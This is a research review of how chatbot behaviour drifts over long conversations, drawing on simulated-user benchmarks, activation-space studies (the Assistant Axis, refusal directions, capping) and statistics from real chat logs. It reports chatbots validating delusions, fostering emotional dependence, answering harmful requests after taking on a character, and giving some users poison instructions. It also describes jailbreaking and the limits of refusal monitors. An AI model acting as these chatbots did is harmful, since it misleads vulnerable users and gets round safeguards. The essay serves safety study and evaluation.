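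Further training for emotional support did not solve the problem. GPT-4o, the main judge, rated one of the small models, a version of Llama 3 8B with this training, higher than the original for empathy (6.81 against 6.47) but lower for ethical guidance (6.38 against 6.58). When Gemini 2.5 judged the same replies, the gain in empathy almost disappeared and the loss in ethical guidance grew to about half a point. The evidence that the extra training weakened ethical guidance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved empathy.

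*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for emotional attachment to chatbots, instead told its simulated user to expect caution, suggestions of professional help and advice to talk to real people. The simulated user could acknowledge these briefly, but then had to continue the escalation, perhaps less directly. If an observer would say that the character had backed off, it had to revise the message. It could give up only after the chatbot had clearly and repeatedly declined and no realistic way to continue remained.

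This is a sensible way to test whether a chatbot's resistance lasts, but it leaves out most of what people do when a chatbot disappoints them, such as closing the window, changing the subject or taking the advice. If, for illustration, a real person had a 70% chance of carrying on after each instance of pushback, only about 17% of people would still be pressing after the fifth, whereas in *CoMPASS* nearly all of them would be unless the chatbot had shut the subject down.

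### The control conversations in CoMPASS

*CoMPASS* is nevertheless the study that most resembles the start of ordinary drift. One of its four characters asks a computer-science question before an exam, another asks for feedback on a short story, a third shares worries about a friendship, and the fourth, a recently widowed man, makes small talk. Each character's opening message is the same in every condition. After that, the simulated user either treats the chatbot more and more like a person, grows attached to it, comes to depend on it, or does all three. In the control condition, the user does none of these.

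Claude Sonnet 4 played all four characters in conversations of up to 12 turns with eight of the chatbots that consumers could use for free in April 2026. Of the 800 conversations, 160 were controls. Two judges scored each reply on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 meant keeping a boundary, 1 meant neutral, and 3 meant actively reinforcing the attachment.

The control conversations averaged 0.29 on the main judge's scores. Escalating in all three ways at once raised the scores of six chatbots, from a rise of 0.24 points for GPT-5 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear rise. Under the same pressure, Gemini 3 Flash's score for accepting descriptions of itself as a person rose by about a third of a point per turn, while the scores of GPT-5 and the two Claude models stayed flat.

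The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the judge. The main judge was the same Claude model that played the users. The second judge, GPT-5.2, scored many replies as neutral that the main judge scored as keeping a boundary, so its average for the control conversations was 1.21. This left less room for scores to rise, and GPT-5.2 found a clear rise on only four of the eight chatbots. In 7 of 24 comparisons between one kind of escalation and the control, the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions. But the judges ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, so Singh and colleagues treat the ranking as their firm result.

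The controls suggest that a dozen turns with a lonely or unhappy person don't by themselves bring out much of this behaviour, and that what the user says makes most of the difference. But the researchers also gave the control users instructions, telling them not to form a bond with the chatbot or express affection for it. Because one group had to escalate and the other had to avoid escalating, neither included users who might or might not drift depending on the chatbot's replies. A third group with the same characters and no instruction in either direction would come much closer to unplanned drift.

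Singh and colleagues contrast their design with *AnthroBench* (2026), in which simulated users apply no such pressure. It covers 14 human-like behaviours over five turns, and for nine of them at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. This does not establish drift without pressure, because it could occur even if the chatbot never changed. A behaviour with a constant 20% chance of appearing in each reply would first appear after the opening turn about 70% of the time, because four of the five turns come later. Better evidence of change is that a human-like behaviour in one turn made further ones more likely in the next.

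### How close simulated users come to real ones

The simulated user in the *Spirals of Delusion* audit is the least adversarial of the four, because it follows more than it leads. It is still unusually receptive, and the researchers told it never to end the conversation and to restart it whenever it stalled. Conversations in *CoMPASS* open in the most ordinary way, but the users are the most stubborn. The users in the breakdowns study are designed to grow hostile to the assistant, and Deng and colleagues describe their behaviour as adversarial.

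The clinical audit is harder to classify. Its simulated people have believable needs, but the model playing them is also instructed to test whether the chatbot will reinforce a belief or support a risky choice. In some cases, they must not reveal that they want validation or permission. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the method as automated red-teaming, meaning a deliberate search for failures. Their control group, which has no mental-health vulnerability, can show what the vulnerability adds, but it doesn't remove this problem because its simulated users have the same six aims.

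The audit checked whether its simulated messages sound real. The researchers recruited 27 doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States and verified their licences. The doctors rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied or seeing the judge's ratings. They gave the user messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and rated 80% of them broadly plausible or genuine. On the safety of the chatbot's replies, their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, slightly above the 0.41 between one doctor and another. The judge therefore predicted a doctor's rating about as well as a second doctor would have, though neither predicted it very well. Only ten doctors disclosed a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist.

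The doctors saw one message and one reply at a time, so their ratings support the wording of the messages but don't show whether a person would write the eighth message after receiving the previous seven replies. In one conversation from the *Spirals of Delusion* audit, ChatGPT-5 repeatedly urged the simulated user to seek help. The simulated user then said that it was calling a crisis line, later that it was in an ambulance with paramedics, and finally that it was at the hospital. It kept chatting throughout, and ChatGPT-5 accepted all of it. Each message might pass as genuine, but the sequence is hard to believe.

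Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate their simulated user against real conversations. Researchers could do this by measuring how often people in real chat logs persist, back off or leave after similar replies, then matching those rates in simulated users.

### From a simulated failure to a real rate

A simulated conversation only has to be modestly realistic to show that a chatbot can go along with a user. The memo about vaccine vials is enough to show this for ChatGPT-4o, however unusual the user. Comparisons between chatbots are also reasonably reliable when every chatbot faces the same characters under the same instructions, although different characters might change the ranking.

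How often this happens in ordinary use is another matter. The overall rate depends on two quantities for each kind of conversation:

rate in real use = sum over all kinds of (share of conversations of that kind × failure rate within that kind)

Simulations estimate how often a chatbot fails with users as persistent as the simulated ones, but not how common such users are, because researchers choose the mix. In the clinical audit, each of the 30 simulated people accounts for one thirtieth of the conversations, regardless of how common such people are among a chatbot's users. At least one reply was seriously concerning in 72% of the audit's conversations. If one real conversation in 1,000 resembled those in the audit, and all others were harmless, the overall rate would be about 0.07%. If it were one in 100, the rate would be about 0.7%. The audit is compatible with both rates, and only records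 of real chats could show which is closer to the truth.

Simulated users who never give up tend to make the measured failure rate too high, but short conversations could make it too low. Some people talk to a chatbot every day for months, far beyond the 10 to 20 turns in these tests. Singh and colleagues ran one 36-turn conversation, with the same kinds of escalation spread over more turns. By the end, an older Grok model from xAI was calling the user "my beloved" and supporting the user's choice to live entirely for the chatbot. This was a single run with one of the most compliant chatbots in the study, and the simulated user was also told not to back off.

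## Explanations and measurements inside the model

The judges' scores in these simulations were based on what the chatbots wrote, so they can show that replies changed but not why. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. They make different predictions about which earlier turns matter, so researchers can test them against each other.

### What each explanation predicts

Earlier turns may clarify an ambiguous request, as the homework did for the pupil's fifth question. If this is why the answer changes, only turns that bear on the user's meaning or purpose should affect it. Small talk about the weather should have no effect, signs of ill intent should make the model less likely to comply, and a request that is clear on its own should get the same answer with or without the earlier turns.

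The model may instead stay consistent with its own replies, as Jordan proposes, so that refusing leads to more refusals and giving instructions leads to more instructions. In that case, the assistant's turns matter more than the user's, and changing the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages the same should affect whether the model complies.

A third possibility is that the internal signal behind a refusal is weak during technical or creative conversations, so the model complies with a sensitive request after an hour of debugging or planning a story. If so, compliance should be higher after such conversations even when their subject is unrelated to the request and the model has made no earlier concessions.

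Another possible explanation is that the model's character shifts during the conversation. A model that has become the narrator of a crime, or a lonely person's only confidant, may judge requests by that character's standards. If so, compliance should rise after emotional or role-playing conversations and change little after conversations about coding or homework.

Experiments on text alone can test some of these predictions. Researchers who can see inside a model can also check whether the supposed change took place. At each layer, a model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and have found that moving the point in a particular direction can change a trait in the model's responses, such as flattery or refusal.

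### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from the other characters it can play. They used three models with publicly available weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All three date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind current systems, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none was a frontier model. None reasoned before answering, because Gemma and Llama weren't trained to and the researchers switched reasoning off in Qwen.

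The researchers used a language model to help create 275 characters, including reviewers, tutors, ghosts and hives, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 replies per character. A judge model selected the replies that were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations from those replies to get a vector, or list of numbers, for each character. For the normal assistant, they averaged the activations from another 1,200 replies to the same questions, given under neutral instructions or none at all.

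The axis is the difference between the two averages:

axis = average activation as the assistant − average of the character vectors

This subtraction would produce some direction even if the model had no representation of "being the assistant". Lu and colleagues therefore also searched for the main way the characters differed from one another. They found a scale with bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other, with the normal assistant almost at the evaluators' and consultants' end. This scale pointed in much the same direction as the axis, and the characters' positions along it were nearly the same in all three models.

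To place a reply on the axis, one averages the activations over all its tokens and takes the dot product with the axis, scaled to length 1. A dot product multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results:

position = average activation of the reply · axis

For example, if each list had only two numbers, a reply at (10, 5) and an axis of (0.6, 0.8) would give a position of 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. A higher position means a more assistant-like reply. The measure leaves out most of what happens in the model, since all the differences between characters together accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects content and grammar.

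Moving activations along the axis also changes the models' behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models were more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after a push it claimed to come from São Paulo. A push towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful replies to prompts that assigned them a malicious character.

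### Which conversations moved the models

Lu and colleagues then tracked the position over whole conversations with simulated users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. Each set of 100 covered five user profiles with 20 topics each. The models under test had no system prompt. The researchers ran the experiment with each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 as the user, and people read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. The aim was not to break the models' safeguards, though some of the simulated users pressed hard.

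The models moved slightly during coding and writing conversations but stayed within the normal assistant range, while they ended up much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models, whichever model played the user.

The difference seems to come from the kinds of message that each domain contains. The researchers grouped the user messages by meaning and compared the replies that followed. Requests for a limited task, technical questions, editing and practical how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end. Four kinds of message moved them away:

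- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- demanding that it describe what its experience feels like
- asking for writing in a particular voice
- confiding something painful

Most coding messages are of the first sort. Writing requests are mixed, since tightening a paragraph is editing, but creating a rougher, more ironic narrator requires the model to take on a voice. The writing conversations stayed near the assistant end on average, but the novelist might still move the model away from that end by asking it to speak as the locksmith.

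It is less obvious why confiding in a model should have this effect, because a therapist is a helpful professional. When Lu and colleagues took two models before assistant training and pushed them towards the assistant end, the models more often described their purpose in terms of supportive jobs, including therapist. So emotional support itself may fit the assistant character. In the case studies, the models that had moved furthest spoke as devoted companions. A user in distress may draw a model into that role more than into a therapist's, but the experiments don't separate the two.

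The meaning of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the most recent message, not on its previous position. If so, a model moves away from its usual character in a long conversation because the messages become more personal or probing, and a return to ordinary questions should bring it back.

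One case study fits this reading. The user began by assigning Qwen the role of a broker in inside information, and Qwen consistently answered several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions about how to research investments, and Qwen's position rose back into the assistant range. Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

The statistics are weaker evidence than they look. Successive messages in a conversation tend to be similar, so the position may change little between replies, leaving little change for any message to predict. The analysis also didn't use the previous position as a predictor, so it can't show how much the history adds. A direct test would be to send the same message at turn one and at turn fifteen and compare the two positions.

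Another concern is that both sides of these conversations were language models. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) paired chat models for 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies settled into a style that differed from other models' styles. In mixed pairs, some models moved towards their partner's style much more than others did. Claude Haiku 4.5 largely kept its own style and drew others towards it, while GPT-4.1 nano moved easily towards its partner's. Most of these models are newer than the ones Lu and colleagues tested. Ko and Geiping compared the text of the replies, not the activations, so their results don't show movement along the Assistant Axis, but they suggest that a simulated user's style can affect the model under test. Lu and colleagues reduced this concern by using three different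 user models, though only conversations with people could remove it.

### Position and harmful replies

Movement along the axis matters for safety only if it changes what the model will do. To test this, Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations in which the model first took on one of the 275 characters and answered an unrelated question, then received a plainly harmful request. They paired each of 2,750 first turns with each of 440 harmful requests, for a total of 1.21 million conversations.

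The further a model's first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often it answered the harmful requests. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful replies. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. When models were far from that end, the rate depended on the character they were playing. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon was more harmful.

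Leaving the assistant character therefore seems to remove a protection against harmful responses without making them certain. But the researchers assigned these characters in the first turn rather than letting the model drift into them. A model that moved the same distance during a conversation about grief might have moved towards a character more like the angel, so the experiment doesn't show that it would be equally willing to answer a harmful request.

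The case studies provide some evidence about gradual movement. In one, a person or a model playing a user kept telling Qwen that it was more than a program. Qwen hedged at first, but its position fell as the user rejected each cautious answer. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama told a user who was growing attached to it that it had never met anyone like them, and it later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In both cases the harmful replies came after the position had fallen, but the user's messages had also become more alarming, so it is unclear whether the fall caused the harmful replies.

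### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues tested the causal question by stopping the movement. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor for the position and corrects any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis and τ is the floor. In the invented example, the activation (10, 5) has a position of 10. If the floor is 12, the rule adds 2v to get (11.2, 6.6), which has a position of 12. The rule does not change an activation with a position of 13.

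The researchers tested several floors and layer ranges on Qwen and Llama. The best settings applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a malicious character, these settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without an overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the case studies, the capped models still offered sympathy but no longer endorsed the delusion or the user's isolation. Because the user messages were the same, this is the best evidence that the change of character contributes to such failures.

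A 60% reduction still leaves many failures. For example, if a model gave harmful replies to 80% of these prompts, it would still do so for 32% after capping. The researchers also chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones.

It is also uncertain how much users would lose from capping. The chosen floor is near the average position of normal assistant replies, so the rule must also alter many replies that had nothing wrong with them. None of the four tests measures fiction or role-play, where I would most expect a loss because asking for a particular voice can move a model away from the assistant end. The capped Qwen still played the broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives, which is a small sign that the loss may be tolerable. Lu and colleagues consider using capping in real products an open problem.

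### Low refusal activation in ordinary talk

Researchers can measure the signal behind a refusal the same way they measure the assistant character. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses, and that suppressing this direction stops the refusals. A conversation's refusal activation is its position along this direction. As a safeguard, an alarm could go off when refusal activation falls too low.

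Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, warn that such an alarm would not be enough, because harmless conversations about technical subjects or creative writing also have low refusal activation. This is what one would expect, since someone fixing a spreadsheet, for example, gives the model nothing to refuse. Their internal measurements come from one small model, Llama 3 8B, so the pattern may differ in other models.

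An alarm triggered by low refusal activation could give mostly false warnings, because many harmless conversations also have low activation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200,000 of a million conversations are harmless technical or creative ones with low activation, and that another 100 have low activation because a safeguard has failed. An alarm that caught every failure would also flag the 200,000, so only about one warning in 2,000 would be right. Lowering the threshold would help only if the failures had lower activation than the harmless conversations.

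The finding gives only limited support to the idea that technical talk weakens refusals. Low activation before a sensitive request shows only that the model has no reason to refuse yet. The activation might jump as soon as the request arrives, as it would in a new conversation. To show that the safeguard has weakened, researchers would have to compare refusal activation for the same request in a new conversation and after technical talk. Li and colleagues' warning about ordinary conversations doesn't depend on this comparison, but it can't substitute for it as evidence of a weakened safeguard.

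### A formula for a tipping point

Both of these measurements describe a model's state at a given moment. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* presents a formula meant to predict when the output will turn from good to bad. Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, published it in *Patterns* in October 2026. An earlier version of the formula appeared in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025).

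They sort everything in a conversation into four kinds, each with its own vector. For a conversation about the shape of the Earth, these are:

- A, neutral content, such as the question whether the Earth is flat
- B, desirable output, such as "round"
- D, undesirable output, such as "flat"
- C, anything else

To find B and D in a real model, the researchers average the activations of six phrases of each kind. As the model writes, its attention mechanism blends the vectors of the text so far into one vector, giving more weight to the more relevant parts. Johnson and Huo compare this vector to a compass needle. The output stays good while the vector's dot product with B is larger than its dot product with D, and turns bad when the dot product with D becomes larger.

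Good output can itself bring this about. If the dot product of B with D is larger than that of B with itself, each piece of good output turns the needle further towards D. The number of good pieces before the output tips is n*:

n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) e^(P·B/T) ÷ [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)]

P stands for each item in the conversation so far, Σ adds up the results for all of them, and T is a constant that depends on the model's design. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the conversation favours good output, and the bottom measures how much each good piece of output reduces that advantage. n* is the fraction rounded up to a whole number. If the top is negative, n* is zero and the output is bad from the start. If the bottom is negative, good output can continue indefinitely.

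The paper illustrates this with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). With T set to 1, each neutral item adds (0.32 − 0.21) × e^0.32, or about 0.151, to the top of the fraction. The bottom is (0.72 − 0.64) × e^0.64, or about 0.152, so n* is 2 after two neutral items. Adding two items of other content that lean towards D, at (0.2, 0.2), reduces n* to 1, while adding two that lean away, at (−0.2, −0.2), raises it to 4.

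This makes precise the idea that an earlier subject can make a bad answer come sooner. In a demonstration, GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave good or bad answers to questions about vaccines or self-harm depending on what the user had already asked about the Earth's shape. But n* counts pieces of the model's output, which may all belong to a single reply, so it doesn't predict which turn of a conversation will go wrong.

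Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models from OpenAI, Meta and the research group EleutherAI, with 124 to 410 million parameters. They chose models small enough to run on a modest phone without an internet connection, where no company can filter the output. Excluding control prompts, the formula was right in 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt, only three more than always predicting immediate tipping would have got right. Few of the 18 tested whether the formula can predict tipping that comes after a run of good output. Both errors involved negation, because the vector for "The Earth is not flat" lies close to the one for "flat".

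News reports on the published version mention seven models and give higher totals. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports 19 of 21 correct, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports 18 of 19. The difference may come from which cases each source counted.

The six models differ greatly from deployed chatbots. They have had no training as assistants and no refusal training, so the tests cannot show a safeguard failing. The sentence-level check also counted sentences as bad if they were merely wrong, off the subject or garbled, and small, old models produce many of those. Johnson and Huo accept that safety training could move B and D far enough apart to prevent tipping for a given subject, but argue that other subjects or prompts could bring tipping back because the competition for attention remains.

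In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, said that the simplified model can't represent safety training and that the results don't adequately support the conclusions. Johnson replied that the models he tested have the same basic design as frontier systems. That is true of the attention mechanism, but the tests don't show whether the formula still works after safety training.

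Johnson and Huo's evidence about a deployed system comes from a study of ChatGPT-4o by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The study found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 replies to high-risk prompts. The rate varied by subject and between repeated attempts, which is consistent with their formula. But uneven safety training and random sampling would produce the same pattern, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure the vectors. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) extends the formula to Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, and also tests ten deployed chatbots. Pythia-12B is much larger than the original six models but, like them, has had no refusal training.

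### Which explanations fit the fall after one benign question

Jordan found that one benign factual question lowered compliance with opinion requests on all nine models. This is a useful test of whether the model's standards loosen in general, because a general loosening would have raised compliance.

The fall is consistent with models keeping to the neutral, factual manner of their earlier replies, but not with models continuing to help once they have helped, since they had just answered a question. The first explanation predicts that a refusal should lead to more refusals, yet an unrelated refusal made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing to answer. It also doesn't obviously explain why the benign question hardly affected requests for usable content. A direct test would be to keep the user's benign question and replace the factual reply with a mildly opinionated one.

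The results fit almost as well with the idea that earlier turns clarify an ambiguous request. A factual question may suggest that the user wants facts, and the models mostly lacked that information for these opinion requests. The same question reveals little about why someone wants code or instructions, which would explain the small effect on those requests. The two explanations are hard to separate in Jordan's experiment because the factual question and the factual reply always appeared together.

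A weaker refusal signal would increase compliance or leave it unchanged, so it doesn't explain the fall. However, the opinion requests are not a fair test of this explanation, because refusing for lack of knowledge may not involve the same signal as refusing to do harm. The requests for usable content are a fairer test, and their estimated effects were close to zero. This is consistent with a small weakening of the signal after a single factual question, but not a large one. Long technical conversations could still have a stronger effect.

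The change-of-character explanation correctly predicts that a factual question shouldn't raise compliance, because such questions keep a model near the assistant end. It accounts less well for how far compliance fell. A model should already be close to its usual character at the start of a conversation, and if its position mostly follows the latest message, the same final request should put it in nearly the same place with or without earlier messages. The explanation better fits the companion-like replies in the simulations, where the conversations were emotional and limiting the model's movement changed the outcome.

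The tipping-point formula is compatible with either a fall or a rise. If naming a company counts as the undesirable output, a factual exchange might strengthen the cautious answer's lead or bring the tipping point closer, depending on where the vectors lie. Nobody has published those vectors for any of the nine models, so there is no prediction from the formula to compare with Jordan's result.

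## Records of ordinary use: how often drift happens without intent

No published study appears to measure how often ordinary conversations drift to a sensitive subject and get an answer that the model would have refused to give if the user had opened with the request. A direct measurement would need to establish how each conversation reached the subject, how the model answers the same request with no prior conversation, and whether the user had planned to get there. Most of the figures researchers have drawn from large collections of real chats cover at most one of these facts.

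### Flagged messages in public chat logs

The most commonly cited counts come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a website, without an account, if they agreed to the release of their chats. The logs run from April 2023 to May 2024, so they record real users talking to models that are now several generations old.

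Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers (programs that label text) over every message. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of user turns as toxic, and both flagged 3.73%. Of the user turns that OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged, 88.51% were sexual. Manual checks suggested that most messages flagged by only one classifier really were toxic, so each classifier probably missed many toxic messages.

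The share of messages flagged doesn't show how each conversation developed. In 100 conversations of five user messages each, 50 flagged messages would be a rate of 10%. Those 50 could be all the messages from ten people who wrote erotica from the start, which involves no drift, or the fifth messages of 50 conversations that had been ordinary until then.

A few determined users can also raise the count. Zhao and colleagues found that people were pasting in jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its restrictions) copied from the internet. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times. One of them accounted for 3,903 of those appearances but came from only 211 users.

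A flag also doesn't mean that the model would have refused. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that refusals made up under 1% of the model's replies in samples from WildChat. The Moderation tool alone flagged 6.05% of user turns, so even if every refusal had followed a flagged message, about five-sixths of the flagged messages would not have been refused. Many of those messages may have been harmless, or the older models may have answered messages they should have refused.

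About 59% of WildChat conversations ended after a single exchange, so they could not have drifted. Only 3.7% went beyond ten turns.

### Where in the conversation the flags fall

The closest published figures on position come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chats. They were collected from April to August 2023 on a demonstration site and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors test and compare models. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed the collection's 777,453 English conversations with 25 models. They were studying hostility towards chatbots but also report how often OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged any user message.

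The tool flagged 4.03% of opening messages and 3.25% of later ones. By these figures, about 57% of all flagged messages were openings. People who raised a flagged subject often did so in their first message rather than drifting into it. Some of the later flags must also belong to conversations that had been explicit from the start.

By their figures, at least one user message set off either the Moderation tool or a list of hostile and manipulative phrases in 6.82% of conversations, and the tool had already flagged the opening message in 4.03%. At most 2.8% of conversations could therefore have opened without a flag from the tool and received one later. The true share of unintended drift is probably lower, since the 2.8% includes conversations that set off only the list of phrases and any in which the user had planned the shift.

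This limit applies only to subjects the tool checks for. Its categories in this collection cover hate, harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but not instructions about drugs or weapons. It also assessed each message separately, so it might miss the pupil's fifth chemistry question or the novelist's "how does he get the door open?"

Zeng and colleagues warn against treating traffic from a site for testing models as ordinary use, and their results support this. Even after they removed duplicates, the share of opening messages flagged for harassment or hate varied at least fifteenfold between models. After the model had replied, the variation was about sevenfold. Most of the difference between models therefore came from the people each one attracted, or from what those people expected of it. An estimate of drift would also depend on the mix of users.

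*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines how the way people phrase requests settles over time, using about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 WildChat users. It analyses only the opening prompt of each session because later messages depend so much on what came before. This is sensible for studying phrasing, but it excludes every turn in which drift could occur.

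### Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations

Companies that run chatbots can study far more conversations than any public collection holds. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 on Claude.ai, Claude's consumer site. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool that lets researchers study patterns in conversations without reading users' messages.

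The study measures "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation for all three, and for conditions that might make harm more likely, such as the user being vulnerable.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. Signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. The risk was concentrated in non-technical subjects, especially relationships and lifestyle, and health and wellness.

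This pattern fits the simulations and the measurements inside models, where emotional conversations also caused more trouble than technical ones, but it isn't evidence that the conversations drifted. In one group, users had Claude write complete romantic messages and advise them on how long to wait before sending them, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. A user could have asked for that in the first message and stayed on the same subject throughout.

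Drift can also occur without any sign of disempowerment. If the chemistry conversation ended with hazardous instructions, the pupil might still have accurate beliefs and act on their own values. The complaint about a colleague is closer to what the study measures, because Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called third parties "toxic" or "narcissistic". Even there, the rating identifies conversations that went badly without recording where they began.

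Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had submitted feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over that period, particularly after May 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the mix of people who send feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so complaints would be a poor way to find them.

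### OpenAI's figures and the Journal's report

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The estimates for possible psychosis or mania were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, and those for unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT were 0.15% and 0.03%. OpenAI cautions that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

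In these figures, the share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, so the unit of counting matters a great deal. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.15% of that is about 1.2 million people. None of the estimates separates a person who opened ChatGPT to talk about suicide from one who came for help with an essay and raised it an hour later.

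There is much less public evidence about hazardous subjects. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries were about poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Pearl adds that the Journal's report doesn't fully explain how the queries were detected, though it strongly implies that they came from real use and not from safety testing.

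Accounts of the report differ on when the queries were made. Pearl places them in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* counts them from that summer onwards. According to The Decoder, some users received step-by-step guides, and OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, which it was not legally required to do.

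Even if the number was close to 1,000, it would be only about one in 800,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. The number includes only people OpenAI noticed, so the true number could be much higher. It would also combine people who asked for a poison in their first message with people who reached the subject through homework.

Intent is hard to establish too. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a summary in Romanian, reports that users also asked Claude, Gemini and Grok about making biological weapons, and that it was unclear whether those requests were real attempts or tests of the chatbots. It also mentions a ChatGPT user who asked about a poison and said something about killing their parents. That remark is evidence of a wish to do harm, but it doesn't show whether the user planned the earlier part of the conversation. The report is good evidence that some real users obtained answers they should not have, but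 little evidence of how often drift was the cause.

### What users say they were trying to do

One way to learn about intent is to ask people. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week, and they reported the results in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). They found these users by screening a sample chosen to represent the country's adults. Nearly all of the 906 used ChatGPT.

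Of those who answered the question, 58% said a chatbot had never refused them anything. About 28% said they had at some point tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused, and half of them had done so more than once. That 28% is about two-thirds of the people who had met a refusal, so trying again is a common reaction, though some users in real logs leave instead.

Respondents who had tried jailbreaking a chatbot could give several reasons. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and getting specific information were each a reason for slightly more than half of them. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert count all of this as jailbreaking but question whether the word suits what most of these people were doing.

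The 28% can't be converted into a share of conversations because it counts people, based on everything they remember doing with a chatbot. Someone who rephrased a question once in 2023 counts the same as someone who does so every evening. The survey also asked only about attempts that followed a refusal, so it may miss users who expected a refusal and planned around it. It may also miss users who drifted, since they may not have noticed anything unusual to report.

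If deliberate attempts had a recognisable style, researchers could identify them from the logs alone. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, seem at first to rule this out. They gathered 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and two sets from hacking conventions. In a sample of about 104,000, they compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary range and readability.

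There was almost no difference between text from successful jailbreaks and ordinary text. The average effect was 0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the two groups overlap completely. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20. Ignoring ties, text from a successful jailbreak would be longer than ordinary text in about 60% of random pairings, compared with 50% if the two groups did not differ in length.

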